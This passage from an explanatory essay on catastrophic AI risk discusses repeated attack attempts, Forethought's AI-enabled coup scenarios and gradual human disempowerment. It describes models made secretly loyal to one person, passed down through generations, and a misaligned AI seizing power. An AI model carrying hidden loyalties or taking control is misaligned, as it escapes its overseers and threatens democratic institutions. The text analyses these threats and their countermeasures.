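The calculation also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, but copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. GPT-5, for example, failed every time at some of METR's tasks and succeeded every time at others. If a model lacks an idea that an attack requires, running it 300 times may be little better than running it once.

Targets can share weaknesses too. An attacker might try one method on 300 companies, with a 1% chance of success at each. If the companies use different software, the attacker will probably break into about three. If they all use the same program, the attacker has a 99% chance of breaking into none and a 1% chance of breaking into all 300.

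The average number of break-ins is three in both cases. A criminal who needs only one victim has much better odds when the targets run different software. But a shared program may be more dangerous for society, because hospitals, banks and power companies could all fail on the same day. In this way, a fairly weak system could cause harm far beyond its usual ability if it happened to find the right flaw.

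Most catastrophic plans would need several successes in a row. Suppose a plan has three steps, each with a 1% chance of success. If any failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, each attempt at the plan has a one in a million chance of working. But if the attacker keeps the progress from completed steps and can try each step up to 300 times, the chance of finishing is about 86%.

A weaker AI system can often retry a failed step in hacking, since a stolen password may keep working for weeks. Retrying is harder in laboratory work, because a failed experiment can use up the materials from earlier steps.

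Repeated attempts can also come from more people trying. In the weapons trial, about 6% of novices completed the core sequence, so if 50 similar people tried, at least one would very probably complete it. Completing the sequence was still far from building a working weapon, and AI made no measurable difference to how many people completed it.

Defenders can also repeat attacks on their own software. This is a strong counterargument where organisations install fixes quickly, but a much weaker one where they don't.

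### A few people in place of many

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make their own plans and understand how power works, but a person can supply the plan and the understanding. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges around 2010, had no goals of its own. The people behind it decided what to attack and why.

Large crimes usually need many willing people, though, and some of them may refuse or warn somebody. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and argue that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. A leader with AI systems that could do all these jobs might not need anyone's loyalty.

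They describe three main dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** During a crisis, a head of state might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. If nobody has settled what the robots should do when his orders break the law, they might help him seize power.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could tell the systems that build its next model to make that model secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass this on to the next, until the company sold one to the army.
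- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons research to themselves.

Coup plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. Some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the armed forces from intervening.

#### How good would the AI have to be?

Forethought's analysis assumes AI that surpasses the top human experts, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought says the risks depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025, so its analysis doesn't support the claim that weaker systems are enough to cause these harms.

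A version of the argument might still work for AI that isn't superhuman. To replace a person who could refuse an order, an AI system only has to do that person's job well enough, and most censors and clerks aren't world-class experts. A government that wants to read everyone's private messages has always needed a lot of people to read them. Current language models can sort text by topic or political opinion at very low cost, so a government that already has the messages could use today's AI to find its critics with far fewer staff.

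That would be serious harm, especially in a country whose courts and newspapers were already weak. Forethought warns that surveillance, censorship and propaganda of this kind could eventually lead to an "executive coup", in which a sitting leader removes the limits on their power. But the leader would still need police to arrest people and soldiers to put down protests.

AI companies may lose the protection sooner, because their work happens on computers. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August, under human supervision. In 2025, Forethought considered it very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, partly because it would take a lot of technical work. As AI takes over more of that work, fewer employees will have a chance to notice.

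A successful coup would not necessarily be a catastrophe in the sense of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Many military governments have fallen within a few years, and dictators eventually die. Forethought fears that an AI-enabled dictatorship could last indefinitely, since the ruler could use AI to replace even his closest supporters and to pursue his goals after his death. A coup in the country with the most advanced AI could also let the coup's leaders dominate other countries. Both outcomes would require AI far more capable than today's.

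#### What could stop it?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar believe countermeasures could make the risk very low if people start early. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties, and share powerful systems with several independent groups. Governments could buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person commands enough of it to seize power.

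Replacing an army or a civil service would also take years, and much of it would happen in public, so the people losing their jobs would have time to object while the government still needed them. A war could shorten that time, because generals might accept badly tested systems if they thought a rival was about to use its own.

One commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* noted that anyone staging such a coup would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. A misaligned AI could take power for itself. That risk might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones could go ahead and cause an AI takeover.

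### Losing influence without a takeover

In the previous three arguments, an AI system or a person tries to do harm. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it. The paper later appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

One argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies, much as some governments rely on oil revenue, and would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Companies would need fewer employees. AI could also shape much of what people read and watch, which might make it harder for them to organise.

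Each loss could make the next one easier. People with less economic power would have less political influence, so they would be less able to win laws protecting the power they had left. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of power could become permanent, and could even lead to extinction if people no longer controlled enough resources to survive.

Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough to prevent this. A company or government might still replace its staff with perfectly obedient AI because its competitors had done so. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

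#### Earlier and weaker versions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a related argument in a 2020 essay about persuasion tools. He worried that AI could become very good at influencing people well before it had general intelligence or goals of its own. Governments, companies and political movements might use it so heavily that the public became much worse at reasoning together, and people could then lose their chance to steer AI development safely even if no AI had attacked anyone.

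One part of his premise has come true. AI can now out-persuade champion debaters in text, though most of the persuasive effect faded within months. There is little evidence so far that AI has made whole societies much worse at reasoning, but such a change, if slow, would be hard to separate from the effects of social media and ordinary politics.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of a less demanding route to catastrophe. A society might survive manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption or violations of rights individually, but together they could weaken it until it collapsed in a crisis it would once have got through. This is probably the clearest account of how weak AI could help cause a catastrophe, because it only requires many serious harms to build up faster than institutions can repair them.

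The ability required therefore varies widely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists the competence needed for gradual loss of control as "variable". Kulveit's version would require AI to do most valuable work better or more cheaply than people, which current systems can't. Today's AI can already contribute to all the harms on Kasirzadeh's list, but we can't infer from this how close any society is to collapse.

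#### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such accounts leave out much of how societies behave. He argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often resisted, regulated or redirected new technologies.

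Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. A healthy bank can fail if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of advanced AI might change politics before advanced AI exists. He calls a sudden break of this sort a "social singularity". Local opposition has already helped stop a few data centre projects in the United States, though this is a small check on such a large industry.

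This is a good reason to doubt predictions of a smooth decline, but it doesn't mean the result would be safe. Jedlička himself expects conflict over AI could be severe. Resistance also depends on the power people stand to lose. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so it would achieve little at a company that had already replaced them. People would need to act while institutions still depended on them, which may be before most of the harm is visible.

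*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit's paper, questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI systems with the right values might govern better and give people more effective control over their lives. That could be true of trustworthy systems, but if people misjudged which systems were trustworthy, the mistake would be hard to correct once those systems ran everything.

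Karnofsky would probably worry more about deliberate takeover. He accepts that AI could cause mass unemployment, propaganda and unrest, but notes that civilisation has survived world wars and enormous social changes without seeming to come close to collapse. This is a good reason not to treat every serious harm as the start of a catastrophe. However, people were still needed to rebuild after those wars, and Kulveit's argument is about a future in which they might not be.

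Much therefore depends on whether institutions can still change course. A tax office that automated its work last year could probably switch the system off and rehire its former staff. After 20 years, many of them would have retired, and there might be nobody else who knew how to do the job.
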